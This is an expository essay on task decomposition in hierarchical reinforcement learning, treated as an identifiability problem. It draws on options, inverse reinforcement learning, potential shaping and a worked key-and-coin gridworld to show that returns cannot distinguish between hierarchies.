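# Why rewards do not determine how a task is broken down: task decomposition as an identifiability problem

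## Subgoals, hierarchies and what a return measures

Task decomposition means solving a large task by solving smaller ones. To go to Hawaii, someone books tickets and then travels to the airport, and booking the tickets involves opening a website and entering the flight details. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Pateria, Subagdja and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce programs that divide their work in the same way. Most such programs come from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

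Tasks rarely specify how they should be divided. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a beef bourguignon recipe that includes slicing four carrots but omits sharpening the knife and the muscle contractions behind each cut. A more or less detailed recipe could produce the same stew, and the reward usually depends only on the stew. If several ways of dividing a task earn the same reward, we cannot tell from the reward which one a trained agent uses or which one it should use. How far this problem extends, and what further information might resolve it, depends on exactly what a reward measures.

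### Decisions, policies and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each action. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends on nothing earlier than the current state and action. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

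Over one run of the task, called an episode, the agent collects rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Its return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third, so the agent gets a higher return by earning the same reward sooner. Because chance can affect an episode, training that scores only outcomes uses a single number, the expected return, which is the average return over all the ways the episode might go.

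A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Every MDP has at least one optimal policy (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025, *Discovering Temporal Structure*). An MDP may have several, all with the same expected return from every state.

### Options, and what remains without the subgoals

The agent described so far has no subgoals. It chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced what is still a standard way to add subgoals. Its basic unit is the option, a reusable sub-behaviour with a set of states where it may start, a policy it follows while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. Formally,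 the stopping rule gives a probability of stopping in each state, so an option may also end by chance. A single action is also an option, one that always lasts one step.

A higher-level policy chooses among options much as an ordinary policy chooses among actions. It picks an option, the option's policy runs until the stopping rule ends it, and the higher-level policy picks again. Luo's McGill University lecture slides, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, list this "call-and-return" scheme as the most common way of running options. Options can also choose other options, which allows any number of levels. A hierarchy, or decomposition, is a set of options together with the higher-level policy that chooses among them.

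A hierarchical agent's flat policy specifies the actions it would take in every situation it could meet, without recording which option is running. Sutton and colleagues write this policy as flat(µ), where µ is the higher-level policy, and define the value of a hierarchy, meaning its expected return, as the value of its flat policy. The return is a sum of rewards, which in an MDP depend only on states and actions, not on the names of the options or the points where one hands over to the next. Two hierarchies with the same flat policy therefore have the same expected return by definition, whatever rewards are assigned to states and actions.

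The flat policy is usually a rule from histories to actions, not a policy in the strict sense of a rule from states to actions. An agent picking up an object and an agent putting one down may pass through the same intermediate state, and the right next action then depends on which option is under way. Without the option labels, that action depends on what the agent did earlier.

Although the return takes no account of subgoals, options built around them change how hard it is to find a good policy. They do not raise the best achievable return, since Sutton and colleagues point out that an agent can ultimately do just as well with single actions. In one of their examples, an agent moves through a grid of four rooms, with each step going astray one time in three, and has ready-made options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. A planning method estimated the value of each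 cell in repeated sweeps. After two sweeps with single actions, most cells were still at their initial value of zero. With the doorway options, and a goal that was itself a doorway, nonzero estimates had reached every room after two sweeps. But the wrong set of options can put the best return out of reach. When the goal lay in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never finish the task, since all of them end in doorways.

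In that example the authors chose the doorways by hand, and they said they were not addressing where subgoals come from. Klissarov and colleagues, writing 26 years later, find it still unclear what counts as good structure. An obvious proposal is to choose the decomposition with the highest return. Pateria and colleagues accordingly define the general problem as finding the set of subtasks and the hierarchical policy that together maximise expected discounted reward. This definition identifies a single combination when one beats all the others. When several share the maximum, it does not choose among them, and even a five-step task has many hierarchies that tie.

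### Language models that call copies of themselves

The same structure has appeared in large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, describe a model that can pause and hand a subquestion to a fresh copy of itself. The copy works in a separate context, so it reads its own text and not the caller's. It can answer the subquestion directly or make further calls. When it finishes, it returns only its answer, and the system discards its reasoning. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same set-up.

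This has the two-level form of a policy over options. The calling model acts as the higher-level policy, and it chooses an option by posing a subquestion. The copy then follows its own policy until it returns an answer, which ends the option. Yang and colleagues prove that any computable problem has at least one recursive decomposition of this kind in which each piece needs far less context than the whole. Their proof does not determine which decomposition a model will find if there are several.

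Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a related system for very long inputs. Its top-level model writes code that splits the input into pieces and calls a language model on them. From outside, the system looks like an ordinary language model that takes in one string of text and returns another. A user who grades only the output learns even less about the decomposition than an observer of an MDP agent would, because the flat policy contains every action, while the intermediate calls here are hidden.

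Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the link to options explicit in *HiPER*. On every turn, their language-model agent produces a decision to keep or switch its subgoal, the current subgoal in words, and an action such as picking up a cup in a simulated household. Training still maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards from the environment, as it would for an agent without subgoals. Their method divides the credit for that sum between planning and acting. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 97.4% of tasks on the household benchmark ALFWorld, 6.6 percentage points above the best earlier method. The explicit subgoals, together with the way of assigning credit, seem to have helped training find a policy that is better by the same measure, the sum of rewards.

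### Identifiability

Suppose someone thinks of two numbers, x and y, and reveals only that x + y = 10. The pair might be 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or −5 and 15. Hearing the sum again would not help, because all these pairs have the same sum, so x is not identifiable from this kind of data, however much of it we collect. The sum does narrow the pair to those that add up to 10, and the pair is therefore said to be identifiable up to that class. This is enough to work out that the average of the two numbers is 5. Finding x requires a different kind of fact, such as x − y = 2, which leaves only x = 6 and y = 4. Inferring a hierarchy from the return it earned is roughly the same problem, because different hierarchies can earn the same return. Researchers who try to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour face a similar difficulty.

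### A key, a coin and a locked exit

In a small invented example, an agent starts at a junction. A key is one step west, a coin one step east, and an exit one step north. The exit opens only if the agent holds both items. The agent picks up an item by stepping onto its square, and moves are deterministic. Going through the exit earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

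The state here has to include what the agent is carrying as well as where it is. Otherwise the junction at the start and the junction on the way out would be the same state, although the right move differs between them.

The agent must visit both side squares and return to the junction before it can leave, so every plan takes at least five moves. Exactly two plans take five. W-E-E-W-N gets the key first, and E-W-W-E-N gets the coin first. In both, the reward arrives on the fifth move and is discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each of the four moves before it, so the return is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. Every other plan is longer and has a lower return. An agent that tries the exit with only the key wastes one move and gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. One that goes back to the key's square unnecessarily wastes two and gets about 0.531. The return therefore shows whether a plan wasted moves, but not which item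 the agent collected first.

Take the first plan, W-E-E-W-N, and consider two agents that carry it out. One of them has three options:

- *Fetch key* can start whenever the agent lacks the key. It walks west and stops once the key is in hand.
- *Fetch coin* can start whenever the agent lacks the coin. It walks east and stops once the coin is in hand.
- *Leave* can start once the agent holds both items. It walks back to the junction and then north, and stops at the exit.

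One agent's higher-level policy chooses *fetch key* if the key is missing, *fetch coin* if only the coin is missing, and *leave* otherwise. The other agent has only one skill, an option that starts at the junction with empty hands, makes the five moves in order and stops at the exit. Its higher-level policy makes one choice per episode.

| Move | Arrives at | Holding | First agent's option | Second agent's option | Contribution to return |
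|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | key's square | key | fetch key | one skill | 0 |
| E | junction | key | fetch coin | one skill | 0 |
| E | coin's square | key and coin | fetch coin | one skill | 0 |
| W | junction | key and coin | leave | one skill | 0 |
| N | exit | key and coin | leave | one skill | 0.6561 |

Without the two option columns, the agents are indistinguishable. Both earn 0.6561, and further practice in this world would never make their scores differ.

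The agents do differ in ways that might matter. If the coin lay one square further east, *fetch coin* would keep walking and find it, while the single skill would turn back one square short. A person watching the first agent could also follow its progress from one option to the next. Klissarov and colleagues list reuse in new situations and intelligibility to people among the possible benefits of hierarchies. But a return collected with the coin in its original place doesn't measure either benefit.

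The tie depends on the two agents making the same moves, and when moves have random outcomes, having the same subtasks does not guarantee that. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compare agents that must finish each subtask before choosing another with agents that may choose again at every step. In their grid world each step gives a reward of −1, so the return is minus the number of steps. An agent optimised for finishing its subtasks takes 12 steps on average when it must finish them and 11 when it may reconsider at every step. An agent optimised for reconsidering takes 8 steps on average when it may do so and 14 when it must finish each subtask. The subtasks are the same in all four cases, but the flat policies differ, because after an unlucky move another subtask can become the better choice, and only an agent that is free to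 reconsider will switch to it. The returns differ because the behaviour does, as the definition of Sutton and colleagues implies. In the key-and-coin world every move has its intended result and both agents already earn the highest return available, so freedom to reconsider could not improve their returns.

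## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

Someone who knows the reward in the key-and-coin world and watches the agent's moves still cannot tell which options the agent has. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer instead tries to work out the reward from the agent's behaviour, knowing how the world responds to each action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse. Engineers use IRL when good driving is easier to demonstrate than to write down as a reward. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and researchers have worked out exactly which ones for several kinds of data.

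### Rewards that make everything optimal

Ng and Russell, who formalised IRL in 2000, found an obstacle at the outset. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies earn the same return, so all of them are optimal, including whatever the agent happened to do. Their central theorem shows why further observation doesn't help. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, P_π for the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy π, and P_a for the table if the agent always took action a. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

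(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected return from each state under π. The condition therefore means that no single action leads to better states, on average, than the one π takes. R = 0 always satisfies it, and a region of other rewards usually does too.

Any other constant works as well as zero, provided the agent keeps collecting it forever. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, warns that adding a constant is harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If every move in the key-and-coin world earned an extra 1, for example, the five-move plan would return 0.66 + 4.10, or about 4.75. An agent that wandered forever would collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the best policy would be never to leave.

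Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell added a rule for choosing among them. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they picked a reward under which the expert's policy beats every alternative by a margin. This gives a single answer, but the answer depends partly on the rule, because the behaviour fits the rejected rewards equally well.

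### Potential shaping

Many of the surplus rewards are not constant at all. Ng, Harada and Russell described a large family of them in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with Φ = 0 in states where the episode ends. Then define a new reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. To see its effect on the return, follow a path through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the extra terms with their discounts:

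(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})).

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term is zero if the episode has ended, and it shrinks to zero if the episode goes on forever. The return of every path from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

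In the key-and-coin world, let Φ be the number of items the agent holds, with Φ = 0 once it is through the exit. For the plan W-E-E-W-N the rewards become:

| Move | Items before | Items after | Original reward | Added term | New reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.648 |
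| W | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1458 |
| N | 2 | (episode over) | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 | −0.6561 |

The last column adds up to 0.6561, the same return as before. Yet the new reward looks like a different set of preferences, because it rewards the agent for picking things up, a bit like feedback on intermediate steps, and penalises it by 1 for leaving. Fetching the coin first gives the same five numbers, and a plan that wastes two moves still has a return of 0.531.

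Without the condition on end states, Φ could be −2 at the exit. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) would then subtract 1.18 from the five-move plan's return, making it negative. Wandering forever, with a return of zero, would be better.

### Data sources and their ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a framework for comparing how much ambiguity about the reward different kinds of data leave. The framework treats a data source as a function f, where f(R) is what an observer would learn from unlimited data of that kind if the true reward were R, for example the set of all policies that are optimal under R. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can separate R₁ from R₂. The invariance partition of f puts two rewards in the same group exactly when f gives the same result for both, so an observer can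 at best learn which group contains the true reward.

In the puzzle with two secret numbers, f is the sum, and each group contains all the pairs (x, y) with a particular sum. The candidates don't have to be rewards or numbers, so we can apply the same definitions to hierarchies.

Skalse and colleagues call f "no more ambiguous than" g, written f ≤ g, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Every group of f then lies inside a single group of g. If neither f ≤ g nor g ≤ f holds, f and g are incomparable. For example, the sum x + y and the difference x − y are incomparable, and knowing both leaves less ambiguity than knowing either alone. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining any two incomparable data sources reduces ambiguity in this way. They add, though, that most of the usual sources of data about rewards have similar kinds of ambiguity when the environment stays the same.

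The function g can also represent a use of the reward, such as computing an optimal policy. Its partition then groups together rewards that would serve that use equally well, and is called the use's ambiguity tolerance. If f ≤ g, the data are good enough for the use, even if infinitely many rewards are consistent with them. For example, the sum of x and y is enough to compute their average, even though many pairs have the same sum.

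Their Proposition 2.3 makes the framework much easier to use: if we can compute g(R) from f(R) alone, then f ≤ g. This holds because if f(R₁) = f(R₂), the same computation on the same input must give g(R₁) = g(R₂). Anything we compute from an object is therefore at least as ambiguous as the object itself. If an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is everything derived from it, whatever algorithm we use.

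*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly relaxes the goal for two interacting players. Exact recovery from a fixed pair of policies is impossible when a certain system of linear equations has no unique solution, so the paper looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses. Even this weaker goal can be impossible to achieve from a fixed pair of policies.

### What each kind of data leaves open

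How much an agent's behaviour reveals about its reward depends on how the two are related. Most IRL methods assume one of three relations, and Skalse and colleagues work out how ambiguous the reward remains under each.

The simplest assumption is that the agent behaves optimally. If the observer sees every optimal action in every state, another reward R₂ fits equally well exactly when some function Ψ of states satisfies E[R₂(s,a,S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action, with equality for the optimal actions and no others. (E is the average over possible next states S′.) We can choose any new value for each state, then adjust the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve it and the others fall short by any positive amount. Potential shaping is a special case. The observer learns which actions are best but not how bad the others are. In the key-and-coin world, a penalty of 100 for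 trying the exit with only the key would not change the optimal policies.

An agent that always fetches the key first reveals even less about its reward, because the observer cannot tell whether fetching the coin first would have been just as good. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if an agent may leave out some of its optimal actions, its behaviour is in general too ambiguous to identify all of its optimal policies.

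Agents that make mistakes reveal more about their reward than optimal agents do. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the return from taking a and behaving optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. At the junction, when the agent holds only the key, going for the coin has a Q of 0.81 and a wasted attempt at the exit has a Q of 0.729. With β = 10, the agent goes for the coin exp(10 × 0.081) ≈ 2.25 times as often as it tries the exit. Someone who knows β can use that ratio to recover the difference in Q, 0.081, which an optimal agent's behaviour would not reveal.

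Under the shaped reward from the table, the two Q-values are −0.19 and −0.271. Both have dropped by 1, the potential of that state, so the difference is still 0.081 and the agent behaves as before. An observer therefore cannot detect potential shaping from the choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent.

Behaviour also cannot reveal what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each state gives the same average as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. S′-redistribution also covers arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions that never happen. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to exactly these two changes.

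The answer is the same for the third kind of agent, which maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random (a "maximum causal entropy" policy). Economists knew a version of this result early. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021) with the theorem that such behaviour identifies a reward only up to potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones, where the reward is identified only up to potential shaping and changes that matter only on events of probability zero. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors on the reward's sparsity and rank to address the remaining ambiguity.

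The observer can also ask people which of two episodes is better, instead of watching an agent. Skalse and colleagues consider both exact answers and noisy ones, where people are more likely to choose the worse episode when the two returns are closer. They analyse comparisons between fragments of episodes separately from comparisons between complete episodes.

| What the observer has, in unlimited amounts | What stays undetermined |
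|---|---|
| All optimal policies | Everything except which actions are optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| The exact return of every complete episode | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and rewards the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards the agent can never reach |
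| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions only |
| Exact comparisons of fragments | At least the overall scale, and rewards for impossible transitions; in some tasks, everything about the possible rewards but their order and sign |

The shaped reward in the key-and-coin world has Φ = 0 at the start, so even a complete list of exact returns would not distinguish it from the original. Comparing fragments would distinguish the two, because stepping onto the key's square earns nothing under the original reward and 0.9 under the shaped one. A person comparing that single step with doing nothing would therefore answer differently under each reward.

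Noisy comparisons are more informative than exact ones, because how often people choose wrongly shows how close two returns are, while exact answers show only their order. This requires unlimited data and assumes that people err exactly as the model predicts, which real people may not do.

Nearly all of these sources are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. The exception is exact comparisons when outcomes are random, because they give only the order of the outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 10. A coin flip between the first and last is worth 5.5 on average, so it is better than the middle one. If the middle outcome were worth 9, the order would be the same, but the coin flip would be worse.

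Training often stops short of the best policy, so it helps to know how a reward ranks all policies. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and a positive scale factor. Boltzmann-rational behaviour is enough to recover this ranking, but optimal behaviour generally is not, unless the world has a single state and two actions.

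### Using a reward in another world

These guarantees hold only in the environment that produced the data. In the key-and-coin world, a step west always moves the agent west and never lands it at the exit. A reward for "step west and land at the exit" therefore has no effect there, and a learned reward could set it to a million. If the same learned reward later guides an agent on a slippery floor, where a step west can end at the exit, the agent may keep stepping west to try to collect the million. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action has different effects in two worlds, a reward that fits the first world perfectly can give that action any average reward in the second.

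Skalse and Abate define a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and never exceeds 1. If the new world's dynamics differ even slightly from the old world's, some pair of rewards that the data cannot distinguish is at distance 1 in the new world. This result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. A learner could avoid silly rewards for impossible events by preferring simple rewards, but the data alone would not rule them out.

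Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, because potentials cancel only when the discount in the shaping term matches the agent's. Suppose Φ is 10 per item and the reward is shaped with γ = 0.9. An agent at the junction with both items gets 1 − 20 = −19 for leaving. Each further move inside gives it 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, so if its own discount factor is also 0.9, staying forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and leaving is better. If its discount factor is 0.8 instead, staying is worth −2/(1 − 0.8) = −10, and the agent never leaves. Under the original reward, it should leave immediately in both cases.

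### Watching the same agent in many worlds

If one environment isn't enough, the observer can watch the agent in several. Each new one adds inequalities like Ng and Russell's, and the reward must satisfy all of them. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that further experiments can remove from ambiguity they cannot. Experiments cannot distinguish a reward R from αR + c, with α positive and c constant, because both lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only in this way. An experimenter who can choose any dynamics can settle everything else with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. The one exception is that no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward, because an agent with a constant reward may behave in any way, including like an agent whose reward is not constant.

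*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) also removes the scale factor. A person brings the same private reward θ to every task, and each task adds a known reward of its own. For instance, a driver always cares about courtesy, and today's task also rewards parking. The known reward fixes the scale of θ. Two private rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all tasks if and only if they differ by a constant (Proposition 1). The paper fixes this constant by setting the reward of one reference state to zero.

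An observer can find θ by using a world where the person starts in a random state and chooses between staying there forever and going to the reference state. The person stays if θ plus the task's reward is at least zero. Suppose θ is 0.3 in some state, and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With a task reward of 0 the person stays, so θ is at least 0. With −0.5 the person leaves, so θ is at most 0.5. With −0.25 the person stays, so θ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each task halves the interval for every state at once, so after ten tasks each interval is about 0.002 wide.

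Potential shaping seems to disappear only because both papers let a reward depend solely on the state the agent arrives in. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) also depends on the state the agent came from, unless Φ has the same value k in every state, in which case the term is the constant (γ − 1)k. If rewards can depend on the whole transition, the 1999 result applies in every environment with the same discount factor, so observing behaviour across any number of these environments cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

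An observer who cannot choose the tasks is not guaranteed to identify θ. If the same task comes up every day, the observer learns nothing more about θ after the first day. But an agent that only has to repeat that task can copy what it saw. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of times their algorithm performs worse than the person by more than ε grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown rewards. This bound holds for tasks that arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The agent can therefore learn to behave well without identifying θ.

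The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two layouts of a world. Feedback from the first leaves the reward ambiguous, so the learned reward can fail in the second, while feedback from the second gives a reward that works in both. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, the reward transfers even when the data do not fully identify it.

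### When the model of the agent is wrong

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the observer's model of the agent can be before the observer draws false conclusions. If the observer wants to learn only which policies are optimal, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the observer wants to learn the ranking of all policies, the model can be wrong only about β. That error just rescales the learned reward, since doubling all rewards and halving β leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The maximum-entropy model can likewise be wrong only about the weight on its bonus for randomness, and the model of a perfectly optimal agent cannot be wrong at all. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong beliefs about how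 the world responds to actions.

The assumption of exponential discounting is especially doubtful for people. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so it seems worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

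What such a person does depends on how they handle the conflict. A "resolute" agent sticks to the original plan and exercises, a "naïve" one buys the membership and then goes home, and a "sophisticated" one foresees this and never buys it. For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate show that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. The remaining ambiguity can affect which policies are optimal. In nearly any task that ends after a bounded number of steps, the hyperbolic agent in the gym example would behave identically under some other reward that has different optimal policies from the original when both are evaluated with an ordinary discount factor of 0.9.

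## Which decompositions a return cannot tell apart

We can replace the reward in Skalse and colleagues' framework with a hierarchy H, so that f(H) is what unlimited data of a given kind would reveal about H. There seems to be no published theorem of this sort that covers all hierarchies. The argument below therefore uses their framework but is new, as is the arithmetic for the key-and-coin world.

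### Two kinds of tie

Let F(H) be the flat policy of a hierarchy H, and J(π) the expected return of a flat policy π. The expected return of the hierarchy is J(F(H)). Both steps can lose information, because F removes the option labels and J reduces the whole behaviour to one number.

Two hierarchies are behaviour-equivalent if F(H₁) = F(H₂), and return-equivalent if J(F(H₁)) = J(F(H₂)). Behaviour-equivalent hierarchies are always return-equivalent, so every behaviour class lies inside a single return class. Return-equivalent hierarchies can still behave differently. For example, an agent that fetches the key first and an agent that fetches the coin first make different moves but both earn 0.6561, so only a record of their moves would distinguish them. The agent with three options and the agent with one skill make the same moves, so even that record would not distinguish them.

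Infinitely many flat policies share the return of 0.6561. An agent could fetch the key first with probability p and the coin first otherwise, and every p from 0 to 1 would give the same return. Only the policies with p = 0 and p = 1 involve no randomness.

In practice, training uses the returns of individual episodes, which can be slightly more informative than their average. If one agent always earns 5 and another earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, their expected returns are equal, but a few episodes are enough to tell them apart. Individual returns can therefore separate some return-equivalent hierarchies, but never behaviour-equivalent ones, because those have the same flat policy and so the same distribution of returns.

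### Changes that preserve the behaviour or the return

Most of the ties come from a few simple changes to a hierarchy. The examples start from the agent with the options *fetch key*, *fetch coin* and *leave*.

| Change | Example | Same flat policy? | Same return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming an option | Call *fetch key* "option 7" | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an unused option | Add *walk in circles* and never choose it | Yes | Yes |
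| Splitting an option | Divide *fetch coin* into a step back to the junction and a step east | Yes | Yes |
| Merging options | Replace *fetch key* and *fetch coin* with *collect both* | Yes | Yes |
| Nesting options | Let *collect both* call *fetch key* and then *fetch coin* | Yes | Yes |
| Moving work between levels | Let the higher-level policy choose every move itself | Yes | Yes |
| Reordering independent subgoals | Fetch the coin before the key | No | Yes |

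In other environments, some of these changes preserve the behaviour only under certain conditions. Splitting an option, for example, requires the higher-level policy to always follow the first half with the second. The behaviour changes if the agent uses the extra handover between the halves to change course, as in Liu and Jing's grid world.

Merging two options into one can require memory. Sutton and colleagues define the composition of two options as a new option that runs the first until it stops and then runs the second. If the two options pass through the same state but act differently there, the merged option's policy has to depend on what has happened since it started. They call such options "semi-Markov". A designer who allows only options that depend on the current state therefore cannot always merge two of them.

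Nesting can make a large practical difference without changing the behaviour. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) studies reward machines, which are finite-state machines that track the stage of a task and set the reward accordingly. These machines can call each other. The paper proves that every such hierarchy has an equivalent flat version, but its number of states and edges can grow exponentially with the depth of the nesting. Learning a nested machine sometimes took a few seconds, while learning its flat equivalent was often infeasible.

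Almost all the work can be moved to one level. At one extreme, a single option that never stops carries out the whole flat policy, and the higher-level policy makes one choice. At the other, every option lasts one move, and the higher-level policy makes all the decisions. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (Fox, Stoica and colleagues, 2017) moves partway towards the first extreme. Its method infers options from recorded behaviour. To keep this manageable, it can assume that the higher-level policy picks every option with equal probability, so the options must account for any pattern in the behaviour. In the paper's experiments, this assumption did not noticeably worsen the options.

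These changes are enough to turn any hierarchy into any other with the same flat policy. We can merge all the options of the first hierarchy into one that never stops, then split it into the options of the second. The merged option may depend on the entire history, which is allowed for semi-Markov options.

### Counting the ties

The plan W-E-E-W-N has four gaps between its moves. With one level of options, the agent either switches options at a gap or continues with the current one, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to cut the plan into consecutive segments. The agent with three options cuts after the first and third moves, and the agent with one skill doesn't cut at all. Because the agent never visits the same state twice on this path, each option needs only one move per state and a state in which to stop, so all 16 ways give workable sets of options.

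If options can contain other options, a hierarchy is a tree with the five moves as its leaves. We should leave out trees in which some node has a single child, since such a node is an option that only ever calls one other option, and we could add these forever. Let t(n) be the number of remaining trees for a plan of n moves. The top node divides the moves into two or more groups, and each group is either a single move or a smaller tree. This gives t(1) = 1, t(2) = 1, t(3) = 3 and t(4) = 11. For five moves:

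| Group sizes under the top node | Possible orders | Trees for each order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4, 1 | 2 | 11 | 22 |

The total is 45 trees. The plan that fetches the coin first also has 16 cuts and 45 trees, so the two plans together have 32 cuts and 90 trees, all with a return of 0.6561. These numbers grow quickly with the length of the plan. A single plan of ten moves has 512 cuts and 103,049 trees.

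Even these counts include only differences along the path. An option's policy can also cover states the agent never reaches, and changing its actions there gives a different hierarchy with the same flat policy. If we also count hierarchies with unused options, infinitely many are tied.

### Why more data does not help

Suppose a signal depends on the hierarchy only through its expected return, as the return itself, a pass or fail, or a rank among other agents could. We can write it as s(J(F(H))) for some function s, so it is the same for any two return-equivalent hierarchies. Likewise, a signal that depends only on the flat policy, such as a complete recording of the agent's moves, is the same for any two behaviour-equivalent hierarchies. This is Skalse and colleagues' Proposition 2.3 with hierarchies in place of rewards.

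If the signal is random, the same argument applies to its probability distribution. Suppose H₁ and H₂ are behaviour-equivalent, and a program receives a million episodes and guesses which of the two produced them. Let p be the probability that it guesses H₁ when H₁ is correct. Episodes from H₂ have the same distribution, so when H₂ is correct the program still guesses H₁ with probability p and is right with probability 1 − p. If H₁ and H₂ were equally likely to begin with, the program is right with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, and more episodes or computing power would not improve this.

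The method of Fox and colleagues has this limit. It looks for the options that make a set of recorded trajectories most probable, and it calculates each trajectory's probability by summing over all the sequences of options and stopping points that could have produced it. This sum equals the trajectory's probability under the flat policy, so behaviour-equivalent hierarchies always fit the recordings equally well. On recordings of robot-assisted surgery, the method still found divisions that matched an expert's annotations with 72% accuracy. But it also fixes the number of options in advance and restricts their form, which can favour one hierarchy over another that fits the data equally well.

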